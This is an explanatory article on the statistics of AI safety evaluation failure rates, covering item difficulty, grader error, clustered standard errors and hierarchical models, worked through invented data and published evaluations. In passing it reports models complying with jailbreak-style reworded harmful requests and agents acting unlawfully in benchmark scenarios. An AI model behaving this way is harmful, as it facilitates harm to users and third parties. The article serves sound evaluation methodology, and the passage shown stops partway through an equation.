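# Estimating failure rates in AI safety evaluations when item difficulty and grader error are unknown

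## What a failure rate on a safety test is and what is unknown about it

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model behaves in ways that its developer or an outside examiner considers harmful. Evaluators give the model questions or scenarios and study how it responds. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some evaluations measure what a model is capable of, while others look for problematic behaviour. An evaluation of behaviour usually produces a failure rate, the share of responses that a grader judged unacceptable. AI developers publish these rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and consider the results when making decisions about release.

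A failure rate is an estimate, and many of the factors that affect it are unknown. Some requests are harder for a model to handle safely than others, and nobody can tell how hard a request is just by reading it. The model may respond differently to the same request if it is sent twice. The grader makes mistakes. The test also includes only a small fraction of the requests that users could send. Statistical methods exist for each of these problems, but they rely on different assumptions and can give different answers from the same data.

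### How an evaluation produces a number

An *item* is one test prompt or scenario, and a *trial* is one response of the model to one item. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task" and recommends several trials of each, because a model's output varies between runs. A *grader* labels each response as a failure or as acceptable. The grader may be a person, code that checks for particular strings or outcomes, or a second language model that works from written criteria. The measured failure rate is the number of responses labeled as failures divided by the total number of responses.

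Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, reports a typical result. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted a response as harmless if it did not facilitate the requested harm. When testers used the model's programming interface with no system prompt (a set of standing instructions), 94.67% of responses were harmless, so the failure rate was 5.33%. On the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds a system prompt with safety instructions, the failure rate was 0.47%. A failure rate therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, and the statistics below assume that the set-up stays fixed.

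A much smaller, invented data set makes the statistical problems easier to see. An evaluator has 50 items. Forty are plain harmful requests, and ten are harmful requests reworded to get past the model's refusals. The evaluator runs each item four times, which gives 200 responses, and the grader flags 12 of them. All 12 come from five of the reworded items, which failed 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 times. The other five reworded items and the 40 plain requests never failed. The raw failure rate is 12/200, or 6%.

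The model refused the plain requests every time, but it failed one reworded request on every attempt. Someone who saw only the overall failure rate, about one in seventeen, could wrongly conclude that the model was equally likely to fail on every request.

### The suite failure rate and the population failure rate

Each item i has an *item failure probability*, p_i, which is the chance that the model fails it on one trial. Nobody observes p_i directly. An item that failed twice in four trials might have a p_i of 50%, but an item with a p_i of 30% would also fail exactly twice in four about a quarter of the time. *Difficulty* is whatever makes one item more likely than another to produce a failure. A difficult item is hard for the model to handle safely, but it may be intellectually trivial.

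From the item failure probabilities one can form two different averages. The *suite failure rate* is the average over exactly the items in the test:

(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_50) / 50

The *population failure rate* is the average over a wider set of items that the evaluator wants the test to represent, such as all harmful requests of a similar kind.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws this distinction and tries out a statistical model of question difficulty on 22 language models. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Both terms refer to correct answers, but the same distinction applies to failure rates, which count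 failures instead. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, an interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider than one for benchmark accuracy because it allows for the selection of the questions from a larger universe. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set even when the evidence is too weak to tell whether they differ in the wider universe.

Extra trials affect these two averages differently. If the evaluator ran each of the 50 invented items ten thousand times, they would know the suite failure rate almost exactly, ignoring grader error. But they would still have seen only ten reworded requests, and an eleventh might always fail or never fail.

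The same 12 flags support several figures, depending on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Figure from the invented data |
|---|---|
| What share of all responses did the grader flag? | 12 of 200, or 6% |
| What share of responses to reworded requests did it flag? | 12 of 40, or 30% |
| What share of responses to plain requests did it flag? | 0 of 160, or 0% |
| What share of items failed at least once in four trials? | 5 of 50, or 10% |
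| What share of items failed on every trial? | 1 of 50, or 2% |
| What would the rate be if one request in 100 were reworded? | 0.01 × 30%, or 0.3% |
| What would the rate be if half of all requests were reworded? | 0.5 × 30%, or 15% |

The last two rows keep the observed failure rates for plain and reworded requests and change only the proportion of each. For a population of requests like these, 6% is the natural estimate only if one in five is reworded, which is the proportion the evaluator chose when assembling the suite.

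The share of items that failed at least once has a different weakness: it grows with the number of trials. An item with a true failure probability of 25% has a 68% chance of failing at least once in four trials and a 94% chance in ten. Anthropic notes that the chance of at least one success in k attempts likewise rises with k, while the chance that all k attempts succeed falls. If an attacker can retry a request freely, the at-least-once figure may be the most relevant one. It means little unless the evaluator also states the number of trials.

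### Where the uncertainty comes from

Chance variation between trials is the easiest source to demonstrate. A language model normally picks each word at random from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, running each prompt 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model then graded every response as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. Across the five runs at the highest temperature, the label changed on 13% to 24% of prompts. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable next word, the label changed on 5% to 12%, partly because the grader was inconsistent. The models were small,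 with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so these percentages may not apply to the largest current systems.

Suppose that each item's true failure probability in the invented suite equals its observed failure frequency. A single run of the 50 items would then produce anywhere from one to five failures, and the evaluator would report a rate between 2% and 10%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that an evaluator cannot compute this run-to-run noise from only one run per item.

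Difficulty varies between items, and often by a lot. Larsen sorted his prompts into 12 categories by keyword and found that requests for copyrighted material drew compliance in 45.9% of responses, the highest share of any category. Almost nine in ten of those prompts were unstable, by his criterion that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts the general idea in one line:

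s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here s_i is the score on question i, x_i is the average score on that question, and ε_i is random variation around that average, with mean zero. If a failure scores 1 and an acceptable response scores 0, x_i is the item failure probability p_i. The total variance is the variance of x_i between questions plus the average variance of ε_i within questions. Averaging repeated trials of each question reduces only the variance within questions.

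The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between items. It would be 1 if every item either always failed or never did, and 0 if all items had the same failure probability. The standard analysis-of-variance estimate for the invented data is about 0.59, so a second trial of the same item adds much less information about the population than a trial of a new one. The measure also applies to a *cluster*, a group of items that share a source or template and so tend to fail together. If one template had produced all ten reworded requests, the five failures would look more like repeated evidence of one weakness than evidence of five separate ones.

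After the model responds, the grader can mislabel the response. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. A grader that flags 45 of 50 true failures has a sensitivity of 90%. If it also wrongly flags 4 of 200 acceptable responses, its specificity is 98%. When failures are rare, even a slightly low specificity can greatly inflate the measured failure rate. With a specificity of 94%, a model that never failed would still get about 12 flags in 200 responses, the same number as in the invented data. Random errors would be very unlikely to all fall on five items, but a grader can also make the same mistake each time it grades a certain kind of item. Evaluators measure such errors by comparing the grader's labels with *reference labels*, a small set of trusted labels, usually from people.

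Larsen had two language models grade the responses of Llama 3.1 8B, one of his four models. Across the 20 runs, 32% of prompts changed category according to one grader's labels and 27.3% according to the other's. *Ask Which, Not How Good* isolates the error that arises when a judge treats some systems differently from others, and finds that only adding judges, not collecting more items, reduces it.

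A grader can be strict without being wrong. Anthropic describes its grading of single harmful requests as deliberately conservative. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but then gave details on making an injection safer. Anthropic's evaluation flagged many responses like this for their procedural detail, although many also discouraged drug use. Another evaluator might have passed them. A grader's sensitivity and specificity are defined only after the evaluator decides what counts as a true failure.

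The choice of items may affect the failure rate more than anything else. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to talk a model past its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% failure rate applies only to that set and does not estimate how often it gives forbidden help across everything people ask it about computer security. OpenAI also compared the two models on challenging requests from real use and from human testers trying to provoke failures. A different mix of these sources could well have produced a different rate.

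Anthropic's results on suicide and self-harm show how much the format of a test item can matter. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.30% of the time on single prompts sent through the API, but behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of longer simulated conversations. The grading criteria also differed, so the gap does not come from difficulty alone. Anthropic also notes that routine updates to its evaluations have changed the results for older models from one system card to the next. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to be sure such results reveal much beyond the specific settings in which evaluators test a model.

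### The statistical vocabulary

A *nuisance parameter* is an unknown quantity that affects the data but is not what the evaluator wants to estimate. When the evaluator wants the population failure rate, each item's failure probability is a nuisance parameter. If item 43 is harder, for example, the data will contain more flags.

*Integrating out* a nuisance parameter (or marginalising over it) means averaging over all its plausible values, each weighted by how plausible it is, instead of fixing it at one value. Suppose an item is equally likely to be easy, with a failure probability of 2%, or hard, with 40%. The chance that it fails on a single trial is the average of the two, 21%. The chance that it fails four times in a row, as one of the invented items did, is about 0.00002% if it is easy and 2.56% if it is hard, which averages to 1.28%. An analyst who fixed the failure probability at 21%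 would compute 0.21 to the fourth power, or 0.19%, and so would make four failures in a row look nearly seven times rarer than they are.

The weights in such an average depend on the *prior*, the probability distribution that the analyst gives to an unknown quantity before seeing the data. One of the plain requests had no failures in four trials. If the prior treats every failure probability between 0 and 100% as equally likely, the estimate after those trials is one in six, or about 17%. If the prior is instead equivalent to 20 earlier trials with one failure, the same four trials give an estimate of one in 24, or about 4%.

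An interval shows how uncertain an estimate is. A *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. A *credible interval* contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data, the statistical model and the prior. For an invented item that failed twice in four trials, a standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 93%. With the flat prior from the previous paragraph, the 95% credible interval runs from 15% to 85%. Both intervals are wide because four trials provide little information about a single item. An interval labelled "confidence" in a published table may technically be a credible interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, explicitly uses "confidence interval" for both kinds. Many papers give no interval. Arawjo cites a count of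 more than 400 published benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

An interval method's *coverage* is how often its intervals contain the true value, which can be less often than the stated level. To measure coverage, an analyst can simulate 1,000 evaluations with a known failure rate and compute a 95% interval from each. If 880 of the intervals contain the known rate, coverage is 88%, below the stated 95%. Arawjo aims for coverage slightly above the stated level, reasoning that an interval that is slightly too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow.

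Items are *exchangeable* if shuffling their order or labels leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. In practice, the evaluator knows nothing about the items that would suggest more frequent failures on item 7 than on item 31. The 40 plain requests may well be exchangeable with one another, but the full set of 50 is not once the evaluator knows which ten are reworded. Exchangeability lets an analyst treat the items as draws from a common distribution and learn about one from the others, though the way people select test items can make them non-exchangeable.

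### Approaches and disputes

Evaluators have three main ways to estimate a failure rate from flagged responses when item difficulty is unknown. They can average over the items and use the spread of item scores as a proxy for difficulty. They can model difficulty as a random variable and integrate it out. Or they can calibrate the items in advance by estimating each one's difficulty from other models' responses. Researchers still disagree about how often the resulting intervals contain the true rate, how much the prior affects the estimate when failures are rare, how to correct for grader error, and whether a hand-assembled suite can represent any population beyond itself.

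## Averaging over the items without modelling difficulty

An evaluator can estimate the population failure rate without knowing how hard any item is. Miller treats the items as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, averages their results, and uses the spread between items to estimate how far off the average could be. The mix of hard and easy items in the test depends partly on luck, but the spread already reflects this, because items that differ greatly in difficulty will also differ greatly in how often they produce failures.

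The best argument for this approach is that the evaluator has to assume little. Safety data can have an awkward shape, as in the invented suite, where 45 items never failed and one failed every time, and a statistical model of difficulty may fit such data badly. Averaging relies instead on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve, whatever distribution the draws come from, as long as its variance is finite. The evaluator needs enough independent items, but no prior and no theory of what makes a request hard. Two analysts with the same data will get the same interval. NIST also notes that methods of this kind need fewer assumptions than regression models that estimate difficulty.

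### The variance of the average

Suppose the test has n items with K trials each. Let B be the variance between items (the variance of p_i across the population) and W the average variance within items (the average of p_i(1 − p_i)).

An item's observed failure frequency misses the population rate for two reasons. The item may be harder or easier than average, which contributes a variance of B. The K trials may also produce more or fewer failures than p_i would suggest. Averaging K independent trials divides that variance by K, so it contributes W/K. Trial noise averages zero on every item, hard or easy, so the two errors are uncorrelated and their variances add up to B + W/K. Averaging over n independently drawn items then divides the total by n:

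variance of the measured rate = B/n + W/(nK)

The evaluator doesn't need to estimate B and W separately, because the sample variance of the item frequencies, s², estimates B + W/K. The standard error (the typical size of the error in the measured rate) is therefore the square root of s²/n. In the invented data, s² is 0.0397 and n is 50, so the standard error is 2.8 percentage points.

Separating the two components takes at least two trials per item. To estimate W, the evaluator multiplies each item's observed p(1 − p) by K/(K − 1) and averages the results, which gives 0.0233 here. B is then 0.0397 − 0.0233/4, or 0.0339. The evaluator can use W and B to compute the standard error under three assumptions about the 6%.

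| Assumption | Variance | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 items are all that matters | W/(nK) | 1.1 points | 3.9% to 8.1% |
| The 200 responses are independent (wrong) | (B + W)/(nK) | 1.7 points | 2.7% to 9.3% |
| The 50 items are a sample of a population | B/n + W/(nK) | 2.8 points | 0.5% to 11.5% |

The interval in the middle row comes from putting 6% and 200 responses into the usual formula for a proportion. It is too narrow for the population failure rate, because the four responses to each item share its difficulty, and too wide for the suite failure rate, because the difficulty of these 50 items is part of what the evaluator is measuring and should not count as noise.

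Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same mistake on real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under each of two prompts, and an online judge decided whether each program worked. The pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the 99 problems tested. With corrected intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

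The figure of 2.8 points was also calculated as if the mix of items were random. A random draw of 50 requests from a population in which one in five is reworded might contain seven reworded requests or thirteen, but the evaluator deliberately chose ten. If every version of the suite would have ten reworded and 40 plain requests, the evaluator should compute the standard error within each group and combine the two. The standard error is 11.7 points for the reworded requests and zero for the plain ones, because none of the plain ones failed. The reworded requests make up a fifth of the suite, so the standard error of the overall rate is 2.3 points. This may be slightly too low, since 160 refusals do not prove that the true failure rate on plain requests is zero.

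### More items or more trials

Extra trials per item shrink only the second term of the variance, while extra items shrink both. Doubling the trials in the invented suite from four to eight would lower the standard error from 2.8 to about 2.7 points, and even unlimited trials would leave it at 2.6. Doubling the items to 100 instead would lower it to about 2.0. With the total held at 200 responses, the standard error would be 1.7 points for 200 items run once each and 3.8 points for 25 items run eight times each.

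The *design effect* measures this loss. It is the true variance of the estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the responses were independent. Dividing the last row of the table by the middle row gives

design effect = 1 + (K − 1)ρ

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W). With four trials and a ρ of 0.59, the design effect is about 2.8. (It is a ratio of variances, and only by coincidence matches the standard error of 2.8 points.) The 200 responses therefore reveal about as much about the population as 71 responses to 71 different items would.

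Repetition helps less the more sharply the items divide into ones that always fail and ones that never do. In Miller's example, item probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so W is twice as large as B. A second trial of each item then cuts the variance by a third, four trials cut it in half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. Zhou and colleagues found that repetition would help much less. About 80% of their problems had the same result on all five runs, and the median intraclass correlation was 0.744. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the single-run interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. They used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, so a model that varies more from run to run could benefit more.

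Cost can still justify repetition. Writing and checking a new item may take an expert an hour, while another trial costs almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of trials that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget:

best K = √[(W/B) × (cost of an item / cost of a trial)]

For the invented suite, W/B is 0.69, so four trials per item would be best if a new item cost about 23 times as much as a trial. Zhou and colleagues also give a reason to repeat trials that has little to do with precision. An interval for the suite failure rate requires separating B from W, and they find two or three trials per item enough to do this.

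Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce trial noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose each item calls for a one-word answer, and the chance of failure is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. At temperature zero, the model always fails items whose chance of failure was above 50% and never fails the others, so an item that users would see fail 30% of the time never fails in the evaluation. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

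Repeating trials helps much more when the evaluator compares two models on the same items. Items that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item and averaging the differences cancels much of the shared difficulty. Trial noise then makes up more of the remaining variation. Miller recommended both this paired comparison and repeated trials but, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gave no data on how much the repetition matters. Wang measured this across many pairs of models and found that trial noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models that each solve about half must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing alone or averaging over repeated trials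 alone lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who studied one model's score at a time. An evaluator has good reason to run each item many times when testing whether a new model fails less often than its predecessor, but should look for more items when estimating how often the new model fails across a population.

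### When items share a source

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator drew the items independently. Test authors often write several items from one template, or ask several questions about one document. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for such tests. The evaluator takes each item's deviation from the overall average and adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring:

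clustered variance = (1/n²) × Σ over clusters of (sum of the cluster's deviations)²

If items in a cluster tend to fail together, their deviations have the same sign and the squared sum is large. If the items are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary variance. If the items in each cluster always all pass or all fail, each cluster counts as a single observation.

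Suppose the ten reworded requests in the invented suite came from five templates, two from each. The items that failed four and three times share a template, as do the two that failed twice. The item that failed once shares a template with one that never failed, and the last two templates produced no failures. Each template is a cluster, and so is each of the 40 plain requests, which are unrelated to each other. The clustered standard error is 3.8 points, compared with 2.8 when all 50 items are treated as independent.

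Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The test therefore provided about as much information as 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it was 1.10.

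The evaluator still has to decide which groups count as clusters. Items in a safety test may share a template, language, policy area or author, and failures may correlate within each of these groups. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that correlation alone is no reason to cluster. For an average, the choice depends on how the items were sampled. If the evaluator picked a few templates out of many and then wrote items from each, the standard errors need clustering by template. If the evaluator drew items at random from the whole population, clustering would make the interval needlessly wide, even if items from the same template behave alike. An earlier version of the paper (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) explains that clustering is needed in the first case because the population contains clusters that the sample does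 not.

If a test covers seven languages, there is reason to cluster by language when the seven stand for all the languages that users might write in, but not when the developer only wants to know how the model behaves in those seven, because then no language is missing from the sample. The test results don't show which case applies, because they contain no information about how the evaluator selected the languages. The choice can greatly change the standard error. In a regression of American earnings on college attendance, Abadie and colleagues found that clustering by state made the standard error more than 20 times larger. Their own method, which accounts for every state being in the sample, made it about three times larger.

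### EU-Agent-Bench: 60 requests or 600?

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, break EU law when a user makes an ordinary request. The researchers wrote 60 requests, ten in each of six areas of law. In the data protection area, the agent works for a car insurer and handles dashcam footage. One user asks it to summarise a video, including the relevant sounds, and the response counts as unlawful if the agent switches on voice detection. A language model then wrote nine variations of each request, changing only names, numbers and minor wording. The researchers ran each of the resulting 600 requests ten times on seven models.

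The paper reports two 95% intervals for each model, one treating the 600 requests as independent and one clustering them by the 60 originals. GPT-4.1 acted lawfully in 49.5% of the trials that counted, with an interval of 45.7% to 53.2% assuming independence and 40.2% to 58.8% with clustering. For six of the seven models, the clustered interval is between 2.5 and 3 times as wide as the ordinary one. For the seventh, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper prints the same interval twice, which is probably a mistake, since that interval is about as wide as the other models' clustered intervals.

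Squaring those ratios gives design effects of roughly 6 to 9. Depending on the model, the 600 requests therefore gave about as much information about the population rate as 66 to 98 unrelated ones would have. The researchers started with 60 requests, so the 540 variations they generated, with 5,400 trials per model, added rather little, although the ordinary intervals make the results look precise. The clustered intervals for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek Chat v3, which acted lawfully 40.6% of the time, overlap by almost nine points, even though the two models look clearly different by the ordinary intervals. Overlap does not show that the models are equally lawful, and a paired comparison on the same requests would be a better test.

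Even the wider intervals may be too narrow for some purposes. All the data protection requests involve the same insurer, tools and system prompt. If the insurer is meant to represent every kind of business that handles personal data, the evaluator has sampled only one business in that area and six scenarios overall, and the errors should be clustered by scenario. Lichkovski and colleagues also dropped every trial in which the agent did not call the required tool. In the worst area, agents called it in only about 30% of the trials on the expanded requests. The published rates therefore describe only what agents do when they carry out the task, and some requests provide much more evidence than others.

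### Planning the number of sources

Before running a test, an evaluator can estimate how much less precise the score will be because items share sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked how well such predictions work, using a small open model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many versions with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from varying numbers of templates and recorded how much the score varied between draws, and how often an ordinary 95% interval, which ignores the templates, contained the score on the whole pool.

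| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

All four designs have 100 problems, and the ordinary interval has about the same width in each. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in success between problems, so a second version of a template already in the set added little information.

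The design effect formula also applies to clusters, with K replaced by the number of items per source and ρ by the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ on 15 of the original questions and predicted the results for the other 85. The formula predicted that the standard deviation with ten templates would be 2.77 times that with 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. Most of the gap arose because the templates came from a limited pool. A sample that uses half the available templates varies less than the formula assumes, which made the 100-template design look unusually stable. Correcting for the size of the pool raised the prediction to 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 splits of the questions, and individual predictions were off by as much as 16%.

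Some shared sources matter less. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects rather than at random raised the standard deviation by 25%. Already public results from ten earlier systems predicted a 27% increase. A developer that runs the same safety suite on every new model could use its older results to make a similar prediction, although Qiu warns that the correlation depends on the model as well as the test.

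Qiu also tried correcting the intervals by multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect, calculated from ρ. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for the concentrated designs. Coverage was lower for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, at 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. A safety evaluator who reports how often at least one of 16 attacks gets through is estimating the same kind of quantity, so the correction may not be enough.

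Qiu's results on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, support fixing the mix of items in advance. The ordinary interval contained the true score only 58% of the time when each sample took all its problems from 12 of 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level, compared with 99% when every sample had the same mix. The first result came entirely from changes in the mix, although it looked like clustering by source.

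### Too few clusters, and no view of single items

Clustered standard errors need many clusters, because the evaluator estimates the variation between sources from the sources in the test. If one template had produced all ten reworded requests in the invented suite, the clustered standard error would be 4.9 points, but almost 98% of the variance would come from that template's single squared sum. Nobody could tell from these data how a second template would have performed. Qiu tested a related method, which resamples whole sources from the test to see how much the average changes. On SWE-bench, its intervals contained the true score 91% of the time with eight projects, 53% with two and never with one. An evaluator with only a few sources has to find more or use an estimate of the variation from another test.

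Clustering also works only if the evaluator knows which items belong together, so it won't correct for near-duplicates with no recorded source. The bell-curve approximation can fail too when there are few items or failures are rare, so the interval from 0.5% to 11.5% for the invented suite is rough.

The approach also provides almost no information about individual items. It estimates a 50% failure rate for an item that failed twice in four trials, without using the results from the other 49 items. It also gives the five reworded requests that never failed the same estimate as the 40 plain ones, zero. Yet a fifth trial of one of those five is surely more likely to fail than a fifth trial of a plain request, because the other reworded requests did fail and no plain one did. To estimate that difference, the evaluator needs a model of how difficulty varies between items.

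## Modelling item difficulty and integrating it out

The evaluator can model each item's failure probability as a draw from some distribution, and each trial of the item as failing with that probability. Statisticians call this a *hierarchical model*. The evaluator estimates the distribution from all the items together, then uses it to interpret each item's results.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent solves one task 20% of the time and another 80% of the time, and the first task comes up three times as often. The distribution of success probabilities has a weight of 0.75 at 20% and 0.25 at 80%, so its mean is 35%. The distribution describes differences between tasks, not uncertainty about a single task. It is specific to one agent and one grader, so an evaluator who replaces either has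 to estimate it again.

### The beta-binomial model

Nobody knows the true distribution of failure probabilities, so the evaluator has to assume a shape for it. A convenient choice is the *Beta distribution*, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the intraclass correlation ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). If a and b are both large, every item has a failure probability close to the mean. If both are well below 1, most items have a failure probability near 0 or near 1.

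Suppose an item fails k times in K trials. If the evaluator knew its failure probability p, the chance of this result would be the ordinary binomial probability, (K choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(K − k). Since p is unknown, the evaluator averages this expression over every possible p, weighting each value by the Beta distribution. The average has an exact formula:

Pr(k failures in K trials) = (K choose k) × Be(k + a, K − k + b) / Be(a, b)

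Here Be is the beta function, which any statistics package can compute. The formula no longer contains p, so instead of the invented suite's 50 unknown failure probabilities, we only need to estimate a and b or, equivalently, the mean and the spread.

The simplest way to estimate a and b is to match the mean and variance of the Beta distribution to the data. The observed mean is 6%, and the variance between items, after removing trial noise, is 0.0339. A Beta distribution with mean m has variance m(1 − m)ρ, which is 0.0564ρ here, so ρ is about 0.60. (The analysis-of-variance estimate was 0.59 because it divides by a slightly different total variance.) Then a + b is 1/0.60 − 1, or about 0.67, and the fitted distribution is roughly Beta(0.04, 0.63).

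An evaluator could also fit a and b by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable. This gives roughly Beta(0.037, 0.61), with a mean of 5.7%. The difference is small compared with the standard error of 2.8 points.

| Failures in four trials | Items observed | Items expected under the fitted Beta | Observed frequency | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
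| 0 | 45 | 44.7 | 0% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 75% | 65% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 100% | 87% |

The expected counts are close to the observed ones, but this is weak evidence for the Beta shape, because only five items ever failed and many other distributions would fit the counts about as well.

This takes at least two trials per item, as does any other method of separating difficulty from trial noise. With only one trial per item, the probability of a failure is a/(a + b), which is just the mean failure rate. A suite in which every item fails 6% of the time would then produce the same kind of data as one in which 6% of items always fail and the rest never do.

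### Shrinkage

The last column of the table comes from combining each item's own results with the fitted distribution:

estimated failure probability = (a + k) / (a + b + K)

This works as if each item had gone through a + b earlier trials, of which a failed. In the invented suite, a + b is about two thirds of a trial. The estimate is also a weighted average of the item's observed frequency and the suite mean, where the weight on the item's own frequency is K/(K + a + b), or 86% here. The item that failed every time therefore moves from 100% to 87%, and an item that never failed moves from zero to 0.9%. Statisticians call this pull towards the mean *shrinkage*.

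Shrinkage corrects for luck in the observed failure rates. An item that failed in four out of four trials may fail every time, or it may have a failure probability of 70% and have failed four times by chance. Some of the items that failed in every trial will have true failure probabilities below 100%, so the average for the group must also be below 100%. An evaluator who retests the items that failed most often should therefore expect somewhat fewer failures the second time, even if the model is unchanged.

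An item's estimate moves further toward the mean when the items are more alike. If the intraclass correlation were 0.1 instead of 0.6, with the same mean of 6%, the item's own failure frequency would get a weight of only 31%. Four failures in four trials would then give an estimate of 35%, because bad luck would be a more plausible explanation than an exceptionally difficult item. More trials reduce the movement toward the mean. With ten trials per item and the original correlation of 0.6, the weight on the item's own frequency would rise to 94%.

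When every item has the same number of trials, shrinkage does not change the overall failure rate. The 50 adjusted estimates still average 6%, because the upward and downward adjustments cancel. Shrinkage matters for estimates about individual items and for quantities that depend on the whole distribution of difficulty.

A single Beta distribution also treats all 50 items as exchangeable, so it gives the same estimated failure probability, 0.9%, to a plain request and to a reworded request that never failed. Simple averaging had the same problem. The evaluator can fix this by fitting a separate distribution to the ten reworded requests. Matching moments gives roughly Beta(0.29, 0.67), with a mean of 30%. Under that distribution, a reworded request with no failures in four trials has an estimated failure probability of 5.8%. The same method fails for the 40 plain requests because they have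 no failures and no observed spread, so any estimate above zero for them has to come partly from a prior.

### The logistic mixed model

Fitting a separate distribution to every kind of item soon becomes impractical. An item might be reworded, in German, about weapons and written from a particular template, and few other items would share that combination. A *logistic mixed model* handles several such features at once. It works with the *logit* of the failure probability, log[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. The basic version is

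logit(p_i) = μ + u_i, where u_i comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

μ is the same for all items, and u_i is the difficulty of item i. The evaluator can add a term for rewording, a term for each language and a term for each template. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, which the evaluator estimates individually, with random effects such as u_i, which the evaluator treats as draws from a distribution. The integral over u_i has no simple formula, so software approximates it numerically or by drawing many random samples.

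The intercept μ sets the failure probability of an item of typical difficulty, which can be well below the population failure rate. If μ is −4 and σ is 2, a typical item, with u_i equal to zero, has a failure probability of about 1.8%, while the average over all items is about 6.8%. The two differ because equal steps on the logit scale are unequal steps in probability. Making an item one standard deviation easier than typical lowers its failure probability by about 1.6 points, to 0.25%, while making it one standard deviation harder raises it by about ten points, to 11.9%. Hard items therefore raise the average much more than easy items lower it. The 2.3% of items that fail more than half the time account for over a fifth of all failures.

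The gap is much larger in the invented suite. A logistic mixed model that matches the data's mean and between-item variance has a μ of about −8.2 and a σ of about 4.9. Its typical item fails 0.03% of the time, but its average failure rate is 6%. Statistical software usually prints μ first, and an evaluator who converted it to a percentage and reported that as the failure rate would understate the average rate by a factor of about 200. The typical rate is valid as a description of the middle item in the population.

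### Paired and clustered tests as special cases

Models with random effects have a close connection to the averaging methods of the previous section. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, starts from an equation for the score of language model m on question i:

s_im = μ + α_m + δ_i + γ_im

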